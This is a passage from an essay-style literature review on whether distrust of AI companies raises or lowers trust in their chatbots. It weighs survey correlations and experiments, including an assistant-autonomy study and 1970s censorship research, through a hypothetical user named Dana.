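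The same objection applies to the project's other conclusion, that trust "doesn't transfer to developers". In the first group above, trust in the company and trust in the chatbot are quite strongly correlated, although the chatbot is far more popular. The project publishes its data, so researchers can compare each person's two answers, preferably within each country. If people in one country tend to trust everything and people in another tend to trust nothing, pooling them produces a positive correlation even if there is none in either country.

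### When the same people rate AI and its makers

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports how trust in AI systems is related to trust in the companies behind them, using a survey of 1,099 American adults recruited in mid-2023 to match the census on traits such as age, education and income. Respondents rated their agreement with "I trust chatbots" from 1 to 7, and did the same for large language models, robots and game-playing AI. The score for trust in companies combined three questions: how far respondents trusted the companies involved in AI systems, whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted the creators of an AI to be able to control all its versions.

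Average trust was higher for AI (3.91) than for the companies (3.34), as in the Global Dialogues. But the correlation between the two scores was +0.67, so people who distrusted the companies tended to trust AI less, as in the first group of 100.

Dana would answer no to the question about control, which would lower her score for trust in companies while her trust in the chatbot stayed high. If most people who distrust AI companies reasoned as she does, trust in the companies and trust in chatbots would be negatively correlated.

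A minority could still reason that way. If both scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.67 would mean that about 13 per cent of the population had below-average trust in the companies but above-average trust in AI. That is more than a quarter of those with below-average trust in the companies. Some of these people might resemble Dana and others her brother, but the survey results aren't enough to tell them apart.

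The positive correlation also has more than one possible explanation. Distrust of companies may carry over to their products, or some people may be more trusting than others, or more inclined to give high ratings. Bullock and colleagues asked about trust in the government too, and it correlated with trust in AI almost as strongly, at +0.62. Based on their published correlations, holding trust in government constant lowers the correlation between trust in the companies and trust in AI from 0.67 to an estimated 0.43. General trustfulness seems to account for part of the link but not all of it, though a single question about government is a crude measure of trustfulness. Only an experiment that changes what people think of a developer can show how much of the rest is trust transfer.

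The +0.62 also casts doubt on a popular interpretation of the Global Dialogues. Project Liberty's newsletter describes trust as "flowing away from institutions and toward digital companions", and the Collective Intelligence Project suggests that this may be one of the largest such shifts in recent history. If people turned to AI because they had lost faith in government, those with the least faith should trust AI the most, but in the American survey they trusted it less. That survey dates from when ChatGPT was well under a year old, and attitudes may have changed since. But a comparison of chatbots with politicians in 2025 doesn't show that trust moved from politicians to chatbots either, because participants may never have trusted the politicians.

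### Distrust of a government that restricts the models

In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) test something close to the reversal in China, with the government in place of the developer. They surveyed 405 people, many of them students, who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. The survey measured trust in the government and its AI policies, not in the companies DeepSeek or OpenAI. Chinese models filter their answers under state rules, and people in China often need technical workarounds to reach ChatGPT. People who distrust the government might therefore find ChatGPT more believable, and Huang and colleagues suggest that restrictions could make foreign models more attractive to them.

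Participants rated both models from 1 to 5 on cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, and on affective trust, which includes feeling understood and being willing to share personal matters. The table shows the estimated ratings for people whose trust in the government was one standard deviation below or above average.

| | Low trust in government | High trust in government |
|---|---|---|
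| Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.81 |
| Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Affective trust in DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| Affective trust in ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 |

People with low trust in the government rate both DeepSeek and ChatGPT lower than people with high trust in it do. The gap is larger for DeepSeek, which loses most of its advantage over ChatGPT among people with low trust. Across both models, trust in the government correlated at +0.28 with cognitive trust and +0.22 with affective trust. Some participants may have been reluctant to criticise either the government or a Chinese product. That could partly explain why DeepSeek's ratings rise more steeply with trust in the government, but not why ChatGPT's rise too.

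Dana's reasoning could still hold for politically sensitive answers, which the scales did not cover. A user who distrusts the government might trust ChatGPT more on a censored event while rating it no higher overall. The sample also excluded people who had used only Chinese models or only foreign ones.

### Experience and reputation

People know their chatbot from using it and AI companies mostly from the news, which could explain much of the gap in trust between them. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) reports a survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, who rated their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. Those who used it more than once a week gave it 3.43 on average, and the others 2.85. Frequent use may build trust, or people who already trust ChatGPT may use it more. In either case, a frequent user can trust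 a chatbot far more than the company that made it without distrust of the company being the cause.

The students also rated ChatGPT on seven qualities, including reputation. Reputation alone had a weak positive correlation with trust (0.23). When Bouyzourn and Birch put all seven qualities into one regression, which estimates what each adds after accounting for the others, the coefficient for reputation was −0.01. Perceived expertise was the strongest predictor, followed by perceived ethical risks.

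Reputation may still matter even though its coefficient is near zero. A good reputation may lead students to think of ChatGPT as an expert, and in the regression this would be counted as an effect of expertise. ChatGPT's reputation is also a different matter from OpenAI's honesty, since a student could think that ChatGPT is widely respected and still distrust the company. With only 115 participants, the study could have missed a small effect in either direction. The results are therefore only weak evidence against the reversal.

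One of the four students they interviewed did connect a model with the people behind it. If humans can't be trusted to do the right thing, she asked, "how can you guarantee that you can trust an AI created by humans?" Her distrust of people extends to the AI, as usual, while Dana starts from a similar distrust and reaches the opposite conclusion.

### Polls from 2026

More recent polls suggest that AI companies remain unpopular while people use chatbots more. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five people in Britain say they are not fans of the AI giants. The headline of Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes AI's makers as "Even less trusted" than AI itself. According to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), Americans are turning to chatbots more often,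 even for information about their own health, but remain sceptical of AI companies. However, people may use chatbots without trusting them, and national totals don't show whether the people who are sceptical of the companies are the same people who ask chatbots about their health.

A survey's wording can also blur the distinction between a chatbot and its developer. For *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), the polling company Morning Consult asked people how much they trust each of several AI brands "to do the right thing". A brand can be a product, a company or both. A single question about the brand would capture the attitude of someone who sees Gemini and Google as one entity, as four of the 21 people in the hotel-booking interviews did, but it would not reveal the separate attitudes that someone like Dana has towards a chatbot and its developer.

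Distrust of the news has grown alongside the use of chatbots. The University of Oxford summarises a survey by its Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, in which trust in news fell in 29 of 48 markets and reached its lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015. The share of people who use chatbots for news every week rose from 7 to 10 per cent. Social media and video networks also overtook television news and news organisations' own websites and apps as sources of news, so chatbots are one part of a wider change in habits. Some people may be leaving journalists for chatbots because they think journalists hide things, but a person who distrusts the press can hold any view of AI developers.

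Far broader data may come from the polling company Gallup. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, explains that Gallup's 2026 World Poll includes questions on AI awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries, in partnership with Microsoft. To detect even the correlation that a reversal would produce, a poll needs to ask the same people, in matching words, whether a particular developer is honest and whether its chatbot is. It would also need to ask how much they trust people generally and how often they use the chatbot, to distinguish people like Dana from people like her brother.

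## Experiments on whether trust in a developer carries over to its AI

In the American survey, people who distrusted AI companies tended to trust AI less. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a similarly close link across twelve countries. Experiments can show how much of this link is trust transfer by changing what participants think of a developer.

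The result is a slope, the number of points by which trust in the model changes for each extra point of trust in the developer. The slope is positive if trust carries over from the developer to the model, zero if people judge the two separately, and negative if distrust of the developer makes people trust the model more.

### Who can steer the assistant

*Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four randomised experiments on what affects how strongly trust in a developer carries over to its AI system. Trust carried over more strongly when the developer could steer the system, and less strongly when the user could steer it or when it acted autonomously. This makes sense, because a developer's character is a better guide to how a system will behave if the developer still controls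 it.

In an earlier experiment, reported in the dissertation *Conversational AI Agents*, Saffarizadeh (2020) manipulated distrust of the developer directly. The 489 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, were given a text about an invented company, NextGen, and a synthetic newsreader's voice also read it aloud. One version was reassuring, and in the other, NextGen had harmed its customers in the past. Average distrust of the company, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.8 after the first version and 6.3 after the second.

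Participants then read about Amanda, NextGen's conversational assistant. The descriptions differed in whether the company could embed its own values in Amanda, whether users could retrain it to behave as they liked, and whether it could make autonomous choices based on its own objectives. These three differences roughly match the three attributes in the 2024 experiments. With the two versions of the company, they made 16 combinations, and each participant saw one at random. Finally, participants rated eight statements about Amanda, for example that it "would interact with users in a deceptive way".

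Bad news about NextGen raised distrust of Amanda by about 1.4 points on average. The table shows average distrust of Amanda for each design, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Company can embed its values | Users can retrain it | Makes autonomous choices | Distrust after good news about the company | Distrust after bad news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 2.40 | 5.47 | 3.07 |
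| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.94 | 5.03 | 2.09 |
| No | No | No | 1.92 | 3.76 | 1.83 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3.60 | 5.41 | 1.81 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2.46 | 3.74 | 1.28 |
| No | No | Yes | 3.25 | 4.21 | 0.97 |
| No | Yes | No | 2.60 | 3.03 | 0.43 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3.22 | 3.38 | 0.16 |

The participants never used Amanda, and in 2020 they probably imagined something like Alexa or Siri. Still, their distrust of Amanda explained 24 per cent of the variation in their willingness to delegate critical tasks to it, such as monitoring their health, but only 5 per cent for less critical tasks, such as buying groceries.

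### Why a weaker link is not a reversal

Saffarizadeh estimated with a regression that bad news about the company raises distrust of an assistant with none of the three features by 1.47 points. The effect grows by 1.24 if the company can embed its values, shrinks by 0.95 if users can retrain the assistant, and shrinks by another 0.44 if the assistant makes autonomous choices. The last estimate is the least certain, because it reaches the usual significance threshold only in a one-sided test, and autonomy widened the gap in one of the table's four comparisons.

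These figures imply that distrust of the company has almost no effect on distrust of an autonomous assistant that users can retrain and the company can't shape (1.47 − 0.95 − 0.44 = 0.08). A user who saw a chatbot this way would judge it on other grounds, such as its past performance, as Dana's brother does.

None of the eight designs showed a reversal. In a reversal, the effect would be below zero, meaning that bad news about NextGen made people distrust Amanda *less*. The smallest effect, 0.16, comes from groups of only 33 and 27 people and has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so on its own it is compatible with either a small reversal or a fairly large transfer of distrust.

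Dana's view of her chatbot is closer to another row of the table. She thinks that the company has shaped the model, that she can't retrain it, and that it sometimes acts on its own. For this kind of assistant, bad news about the company raised distrust by 1.81 points.

Unlike Dana, the participants did not take the model's independence as a reason to trust it. Among those who had read the bad news, autonomy barely changed distrust in one design and raised it by 0.4 to 1.3 points in the other three. The ability to retrain Amanda lowered their distrust in all four designs, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. People who thought badly of the company seem to have wanted an assistant they controlled themselves, rather than one that nobody controlled.

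Getting around a restriction might give a user some of that feeling of control. If so, the company's bad reputation would do less to reduce their trust in the answer, even though having control over a model is not a reason to believe it.

The best theoretical case for a reversal comes from balance theory, which Saffarizadeh used to derive some of the predictions. The theory holds that people prefer attitudes that fit together, so someone who dislikes one party will tend to dislike its friends and like its opponents. People normally assume that an assistant serves the company that made it, which is why distrust of the company carries over. Because Dana thinks the model and the company are at odds, the theory predicts that Dana will judge them in opposite directions.

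The NextGen experiment varied how closely Amanda was tied to the company, but never had Amanda work against it. Researchers could create Dana's situation by telling some participants that Amanda had repeatedly contradicted NextGen's public statements, while still varying whether NextGen had a good or bad record. If bad news about the company then *raised* trust in Amanda, including on subjects such as medicine, that would be a reversal. So far, research has shown that trust in a company can have less effect on trust in its AI under some conditions, but not that the effect can reverse.

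### Whom people think they are dealing with

A theory by the management scholars Vanneste and Puranam could explain why autonomy weakens the link between trust in a developer and trust in its AI. It concerns perceived agency, the impression that a system can think, plan and act. *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, sets out the theory's two main ideas.

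Perceived agency affects whom people hold responsible. People's trust in an AI system depends mostly on its designer when the system seems to have little agency, and mostly on the system itself when it seems to have a lot. People are more likely to see agency in a system when they don't understand how it reaches its conclusions. A chatbot that first refuses to answer and then says "yes" could easily seem to have agency, and a user who sees it that way may stop thinking about the developer's record.

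The second idea is that people hate betrayal, and being let down feels worse when the other party seems to have had a choice. Perceived agency can therefore reduce trust even while it draws attention away from the designer. The results for Amanda fit both ideas, since autonomy weakened the effect of the company's reputation but raised distrust by about 0.7 points on average. The ideas suggest that a user may forget about a bad developer, but neither predicts a reversal, in which the developer's bad reputation would make its model look better.

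Making a system look human is one way to increase its perceived agency, and *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that the effect on trust differed between countries. It measured trust partly through a game in which each participant had 100 points and could send any number to an AI. The points sent tripled in value, and the AI decided how many to give back. Participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so sending many was risky. The game measures trust in the AI itself, and the developer has no role in it.

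Older studies examined whom computer users think they are addressing. In experiments by Sundar and Nass (2000), some participants believed they were interacting with a computer and others with its programmer. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that people who use a computer don't normally have its programmer in mind. Guzman (2019) interviewed people about voice assistants on their phones. Some thought of the voice as belonging to the phone, and others as a separate assistant inside it. Neither study measured trust or distrust of a developer, but both are consistent with the hotel-booking interviews, in which nobody took OpenAI into account.

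A user who has forgotten the developer can still come to trust the chatbot for other reasons. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) attribute much of this trust to fluent language, apparent empathy, quick and consistent replies, and convenience. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals the company sets. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but customers who like a salesperson may give little thought to the firm until something reminds them of it. If a chatbot began placing advertisements in its answers, a possibility Gulati and Oliver discuss, users who distrust the company might likewise begin to distrust the chatbot. Someone like Dana, though, already thinks about the company constantly and still trusts the chatbot.

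People may also attribute a creation's good and bad behaviour to different parties. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026) reports seven studies of whether people think that created agents can be owned, and its subtitle gives the main result as "Bad Is More Owned Than Good". If the same holds for chatbots, users might attribute a frustrating refusal to the company and a welcome answer to the model, as Dana does in her conversation. But the studies concern ownership rather than trust, and a user could make this division without having distrusted the company beforehand.

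### When an AI contradicts its organisation

In *When Talk and Walk Diverge* (Ghasemaghaei, 2026), 349 employees considered a hiring decision in which an AI system's recommendation either agreed with the organisation's stated hiring policy or contradicted it. They trusted the AI less when it contradicted the policy. If people took disagreement with the owner as a sign of honesty, we would expect the opposite.

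A contradiction made the employees feel more strongly that the organisation had broken an unwritten promise to them. Employees who felt this more strongly had less trust in the AI's integrity and relied less on its recommendation. The reaction was stronger when employees saw the AI as relatively easy to understand and when the organisation's message appealed to values. It also depended on whether the policy put performance or diversity and inclusion first.

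The employees' trust in the AI's integrity fell overall, even if some of them concluded that it was free of the organisation's influence or that it was showing them how the organisation really hired people. This suggests that visible disagreement between an AI and its owner does not always earn the AI trust.

An important difference from Dana's case is that the hiring tool took part in breaking the promise, by recommending a candidate against the stated policy, while Dana's chatbot only reported something that the company had supposedly done. People may distrust an AI that takes part in misconduct but believe one that only reports it, even when both reveal the same misconduct. The employees also had no particular reason to distrust the organisation beforehand, and the organisation was an employer using an AI tool, not a developer offering a chatbot to the public. A closer test would start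 with a company that participants already distrust and have its chatbot admit to something the company denies.

### The same model from a university and from a company

Another way to study the effect of a provider is to survey people who use the same model under two names. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) did this at a German university that had introduced its own chatbot. The chatbot carried the university's name and logo but ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as ChatGPT did at the time. Of the 526 survey respondents, 116 regularly used both chatbots and rated each from 1 to 5.

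These 116 people trusted the university's chatbot more, rating it 3.60 on average, compared with 3.08 for ChatGPT. They found the two about equally useful. They were also far less concerned about privacy with the university's chatbot (2.38 compared with 3.61) and noticed fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The same differences appeared among the 68 who had never switched the university's chatbot to a different model.

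Some of this extra trust was reasonable, because the university kept chats out of model training and processed the data within the European Union. But there was little sign that its chatbot was more accurate. When Hannig and colleagues put 50 questions that invite common misconceptions to both chatbots, the university's gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the users' impression that the university's chatbot hallucinated less. The university had set its chatbot to give less varied answers and showed no warning about errors during the chat, and either might have affected what users noticed.

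If a commercial provider made a chatbot seem more truthful, ChatGPT should have done better in this comparison. But the survey did not measure trust in OpenAI, so it can't show how people who distrusted the company rated ChatGPT. It was also not a randomised experiment. Among people who regularly used only one of the chatbots, the university's users did not report significantly more trust than ChatGPT's. The preference for the university's chatbot may depend on comparing the two directly, or the people who chose to use both may differ from the rest.

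Participants did rate their trust in the university, and their answers show how hard it is to recognise trust transfer without an experiment. Hannig and colleagues expected that the more people trusted the university, the more their trust in its chatbot would exceed their trust in ChatGPT. Instead, each extra point of trust in the university went with about 0.34 more trust in its own chatbot and 0.27 more in ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust in the university is unlikely to have carried over to ChatGPT, which the university does not control. Hannig and colleagues suggest that some people may be more trusting in general. If the survey had covered only the university's chatbot, researchers might well have mistaken the clear correlation for trust transfer.

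### "Deferred trust" and the distrust of people

In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose that people who distrust other people rely on AI instead because it seems more neutral or competent, which they call "deferred trust". The study concerns distrust of priests, peers and adults, not of developers, although its title appears to describe something very close to the reversal.

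The participants were 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, 45 of them women, with an average age of 19. For each of 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge, they chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. They chose adults in 35 per cent of cases, AI chatbots in 28 per cent and peers in 25 per cent. Chatbots were most popular for factual questions. In one group of nine situations, they received about 74 per cent of the choices.

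The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict which students would choose AI in three situations where it was the most popular choice. Students with less prior trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it, but the model's predictions were poor. It was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen student who picked AI as more likely to do so than a randomly chosen student who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the model scored between 0.54 and 0.63, with wide variation from one test to the next.

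Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise another measure, average precision, on which the predictions scored between 0.86 and 0.88. These scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing scores as high on this measure as the share of students who chose AI. If this share was around three-quarters, as in the group of nine situations, guessing would have scored about 0.75. A separate model did somewhat better at identifying the students who favoured AI across all 30 situations, scoring 0.74 on the first measure, though those students still chose AI only 33 per cent of the time.

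The main problem is that the students had to choose one guide, and better predictions would not solve it. Suppose two students each give a chatbot 3 out of 5 for trust. One gives adults a 4 and asks an adult, while the other gives adults a 2 and asks the chatbot. Distrust of adults has changed the second student's choice without increasing the student's trust in the chatbot. To show that distrust of people increases trust in AI, the researchers would need to find that students who trusted people less gave AI a higher rating. The review by Everett and colleagues reports correlations in the opposite direction.

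Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite the 2024 experiments by Saffarizadeh and colleagues in support of their idea of deferred trust. But in those experiments trust passed from a developer to its own system in the same direction, strongly or weakly, whereas deferred trust would require distrust of one party to become trust in another. The parties are also related differently. A student who loses faith in priests has a reason to turn to a chatbot instead, but one who loses faith in OpenAI can't get away from the company by asking ChatGPT.

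## Older experiments and field studies on weak sources, censorship and distrust of the news

A user who distrusts an AI company might still see its chatbot as the company's captive rather than its spokesman. Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how audiences respond to weak sources, banned messages and speakers who damage their own side. Most of this work is limited because the speaker did not belong to the party that the audience distrusted.

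### Conspiracy mentality and weak sources

In *Using Power as a Negative Cue*, Imhoff, Lamberty and Klein (2018) examined whether people high in conspiracy mentality judge sources differently from other people. They surveyed 275 people and then ran three experiments with 195, 464 and 225 participants. The samples came from Germany and the United States. Participants judged accounts of the two world wars from either a powerful source, such as a professional historian, or a weak one, such as an amateur.

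As conspiracy mentality rose, powerful sources lost credibility. It is less clear whether weak sources gained it. The paper's abstract says they did, but Dolan (2018), in *People with a conspiracy mentality show less of a bias in favor*, reports that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality did not trust lay sources more. Imhoff told Dolan that the team had predicted that suspicious people would prefer weak sources, but that they seemed to "just ignore source characteristics".

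The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why this matters.

| | Professional historian | Amateur historian |
|---|---|---|
| Low conspiracy mentality | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| High conspiracy mentality, ignoring the source | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| High conspiracy mentality, preferring the weak source | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the amateur becomes as credible as the professional only because the professional loses credibility. Suspicion makes the weak source more believable only in the third row. If Imhoff's description is right, someone high in conspiracy mentality who trusts a chatbot as much as a doctor may trust the doctor less than other people do, without trusting the chatbot any more.

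A chatbot is also hard to classify as powerful or weak. A giant company makes it and it often sounds like an encyclopedia, so people high in conspiracy mentality might treat it like the professional historian. Dana sees it as a captive, which would make it more like the amateur. But amateurs are also independent, since no university tells them what to write. The chatbot is weak only in the sense that a powerful company controls it, which is normally a reason to trust a source less.

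The finding supports the reversal only if suspicious users see the chatbot as weak, disregard who controls it, and prefer weak sources. Imhoff's account contradicts the third condition. Researchers could test the first by describing the same chatbot to some participants as a company's flagship product and to others as a model that keeps breaking its company's rules, then checking whether the effect of conspiracy mentality on trust differs between the two groups.

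Such a study should measure distrust of the developer separately, which Imhoff, Lamberty and Klein had no reason to do. *Mistrust and Misinformation* (Pierre, 2020) notes that mistrust can range from suspicion of all authority to suspicion of one government, scientific body or corporation.

Another problem with the usual questionnaires is that people with high scores might just be readier to believe unlikely claims from anyone, which could explain why they believed chatbots' confessions more readily, if they did. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* (Imhoff and Bertlich, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants rated invented conspiracy theories that an earlier group had found either plausible or implausible. People who did worse on a test of analytic thinking were more likely to accept the implausible theories, but not the plausible ones. People with a stronger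 conspiracy mentality were more likely to accept both kinds, and the association was somewhat stronger for the implausible kind. A careful study would therefore include both a plausible confession, such as the sale of chat logs, and an outlandish one, such as the secret zinc mine.

Suspicion can also be well founded. Imhoff and Bertlich note that conspiracy mentality tends to be higher in more corrupt countries, where its claims about hidden influence are closer to the truth. They also recall the American activists of the 1960s who suspected that their government was infiltrating and undermining their movements. Documents that a group of citizens stole from an FBI office and gave to the press proved the activists right, though their distrust was justified before the theft.

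### When someone bans a message

Dana's chatbot first refused to discuss the company's practices. Experiments from the early 1970s suggest that banning a message can make people want to hear it more and agree with it more, even if they never hear it.

Two theories offered competing explanations. Reactance theory holds that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom try to restore it, for instance by moving towards the forbidden opinion, and it predicts the same reaction whoever the censor is. Balance theory, which also underlies the best theoretical case for a reversal, predicts that people move away from the position of a censor they dislike and towards that of a censor they like. The reversal needs something like the process in balance theory, because it depends on the censor's reputation.

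Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, tested the two theories against each other with 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina. The experimenter told some students that they would hear a taped speech arguing that police should never be allowed on campuses, which most students disagreed with. He told others that the speech would argue that mixed dormitories benefit university life, which most agreed with. He then said that he couldn't play the tape because a group had objected. The censor was either the YM-YWCA, a Christian youth organisation that the students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing political group that they disliked. He also told half of the students that the censor had just completed a two-year study of the subject, which made it look like an expert.

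A second experimenter, who did not know what the students had heard, later collected their opinions in what looked like an unrelated survey. The table gives the average desire to hear the speech against police on campus and the average agreement with it. Both scales run from 1 to 21, and lower numbers mean more desire or agreement.

| Censor | Desire to hear the speech | Agreement with the speech |
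|---|---|---|
| None | about 10.6 | 16.44 |
| Liked, expert | 13.86 | 17.52 |
| Liked, not expert | 4.82 | 12.42 |
| Disliked, expert | 4.81 | 10.95 |
| Disliked, not expert | 5.43 | 11.50 |

(The first figure for desire comes from a calculation based on the study's statistical tests.)

Censorship made the students more eager to hear the speech and more sympathetic to it, except when the censor was an expert they liked. Then they wanted to hear it less, and their opinions did not shift significantly. For the speech on dormitories, which they already agreed with, average agreement moved from 7.21 to about 5 with all four censors, whether or not the students liked them.

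When the message was unwelcome and the censor was an expert, the results do resemble a reversal. The agreement score, where lower means more agreement, was 17.52 with a liked censor and 10.95 with a disliked one, so a worse opinion of the censor made the censored message more convincing. A chatbot's refusal to explain a fringe cancer treatment might have a similar effect. Users who trusted the developer and considered it well informed might lose interest in the treatment, while those who distrusted the developer might start to think the treatment had some merit.

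Dana's case is closer to the speech on dormitories, because she already believed that the company sells the logs. The results suggest that a refusal would have strengthened her belief about as much even if she had liked the company. But her distrust was probably one reason she held the belief in the first place.

An earlier experiment by Worchel and Arnold (1973), which Worchel and colleagues summarise, fits the rest of her conversation better. The students were neutral on the issue, and a plain ban on the speech had the usual effect whether or not they liked the censor. In some groups, however, the experimenter said he would ignore the censor and play the speech anyway. Compared with students who knew of no censorship, those in these groups who disliked the censor were keener to hear the speech and agreed with it more, while those who liked the censor were less keen and agreed with it less.

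Worchel and colleagues' explanation is that the announcement restored the students' freedom, so their reactance faded and their feelings about the censor became apparent. A user who gets past a refusal is in a similar position. While the refusal stands, the withheld answer might attract everyone. Once users get past the refusal, those who dislike the developer may find the answer more convincing, and those who like the developer may find it less convincing.

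These results are some of the best older evidence for the psychology behind the reversal, but they concern belief in one message rather than trust in a speaker. The students knew which position the censor had banned. A refusal rarely reveals what the answer would have been, so Dana had to supply the forbidden message herself. The speaker on the tape was also independent of the censor, and users would have to see the model as similarly separate from its developer for the result to apply. The 1975 study had only six small groups of students in each condition and tested opinions about campus life rather than factual claims.

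Censorship can also hurt the censor's reputation. Students who learned that the YM-YWCA had banned a speech generally liked the organization less (4.21 on a scale from 1, like, to 10, dislike, compared with 3.27 for students who heard of no ban). The John Birch Society's rating stayed at about 7.5, perhaps because students already had low expectations of it. A refusal could therefore make users somewhat distrustful of a developer they had liked. The refusal would then be the cause of both their distrust and their greater interest in the forbidden answer.

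Worchel and colleagues conclude that a censor would gain nothing by explaining its reasons. The students thought no better of the YM-YWCA's reasons when it appeared to be an expert than when it didn't, yet they reacted in almost opposite ways in the two cases. But the researchers didn't compare a good explanation with a bad one, so the results are little help in deciding whether a chatbot should explain its refusals.

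People can like a censor's opponent without believing what the opponent says. In *My Enemy's Enemy Is My Friend*, Aronson and Cope (1968) found that people like someone who punishes their enemy, even when nothing suggests that this person shares their attitudes. A user who enjoys seeing a chatbot embarrass a company may come to like the chatbot in the same way, but still not trust it for medical advice.

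### Speakers who argue against their own side

Legal scholars and judges have reasons to think that statements against interest are more often true, and psychologists have asked whether listeners find them more convincing. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, finds that a highly credible source usually persuades better than one with little credibility, though not under all conditions. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) looked for a way a disreputable speaker could overcome this disadvantage. A criminal who argued for *stronger* law enforcement was very persuasive in their study, according to the textbook chapter *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, from Rozenberg Quarterly.

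Later work examined what listeners infer from such a surprise. Wood's (1978) master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment she ran with Eagly and Chaiken. Participants read about a company that was polluting a river in a small western town. A mayoral candidate gave a speech favouring strict environmental measures. The researchers varied whether the candidate had previously worked with industrial or environmental interests, and whether the listeners were the company's workers or environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

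A candidate who has spent years among environmentalists may be sincere but have a slanted view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. A candidate who praises clean rivers to people who want clean rivers may be hiding his real opinion, which she calls a reporting bias. The speech persuaded people less when either bias could explain it. It persuaded them more when the candidate came from industry rather than the environmental side, and when he spoke to the company's workers rather than to environmentalists.

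Dana thinks the developer creates a reporting bias that keeps the model from saying what it knows. A "yes" looks honest to her because it goes against the developer's pressure, but it also agrees with her leading question. In the experiment, participants discounted a candidate who pleased the audience. If Dana judged the chatbot the same way, she would find the "yes" much less convincing. The finding supports the suppressed-truth belief only where users notice the developer's pressure on the model and overlook their own.

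This would be easy to test. Researchers could show people a transcript in which a chatbot admits to its company's misconduct, with or without the leading question before it. They could also vary whether the reader or someone else had supposedly typed the question, since people may notice flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else.

Slanted training texts could also give a chatbot a knowledge bias, which would need no pressure from its developer or its user.

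Wood tested the same idea with 288 female psychology students, who read interviews with a student named Jim. In the first, Jim spoke strongly for or against unlimited freedom of speech. In the second, he opposed the reader's own view on whether to restrict pornography on campus. A control group read nothing about his general views. When Jim's position on pornography went against his general views, readers rated him as less biased and more objective, and thought factual evidence had influenced him more.

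Jim's effect on participants' opinions is uncertain. The overall result isn't significant at the usual threshold (p is about 0.08). The thesis is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to its results section, opinions changed more when Jim's position fitted his background, but according to its discussion, he was more persuasive when it didn't. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about persuasion, though it is decent evidence about perceived bias.

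Readers found Jim equally sincere whether or not he had surprised them. An unexpected statement made him seem less biased on one question, but not more honest as a person. For the reversal to occur, a user who sees a chatbot contradict its developer must also trust it more on other subjects, such as medicine or history.

Readers also remembered fewer of his arguments when he had surprised them than when they knew nothing of his background. Wood suggests that once they decided he was unbiased, they saw less need to examine what he said. If the same is true of chatbots, a user who takes a confession as proof of candour might check it less carefully. But in an earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken (1975), on topics that mattered more to the participants, people remembered more of a surprising speaker's arguments. Dana cares a great deal about her chat logs, so either result could apply to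 her.

All of these effects depend on what the audience expects. Wood had a separate group of 79 students rate how likely Jim was to take each position, and they rated the surprising ones as unlikely. A study of chatbots would need the same check, because a damaging admission would surprise people who expect a chatbot to defend its company but not those who expect it to agree with the user.

### Overheard remarks

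A leak is also attractive because nobody seems to be trying to persuade anyone. In *The Effectiveness of "Overheard" Persuasive Communications*, Walster and Festinger (1962) had people listen to conversations. Some listeners believed the speakers knew they had an audience, and others believed the speakers did not. Speakers who seemed unaware were more persuasive, but mainly among listeners with a personal stake in the subject. As their title indicates, Brock and Becker (1965) found in *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda* that being overheard did not make counterpropaganda more effective.

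Dana has a personal stake, and the chatbot's answer agrees with what she already thinks, so an overheard remark might work well on her. But a chatbot addresses its reply to the user, so the comparison is weak unless the user thinks the model revealed something by accident. The comparison fits better when a user gets hold of text that seems meant for nobody outside the company, such as a leaked system prompt or the notes that some models write before they reply. Even then, the user would need to know that the text is genuine, since a model can invent a system prompt on request and advertisers have staged "private" conversations for decades.

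### Suppression as a sign of truth

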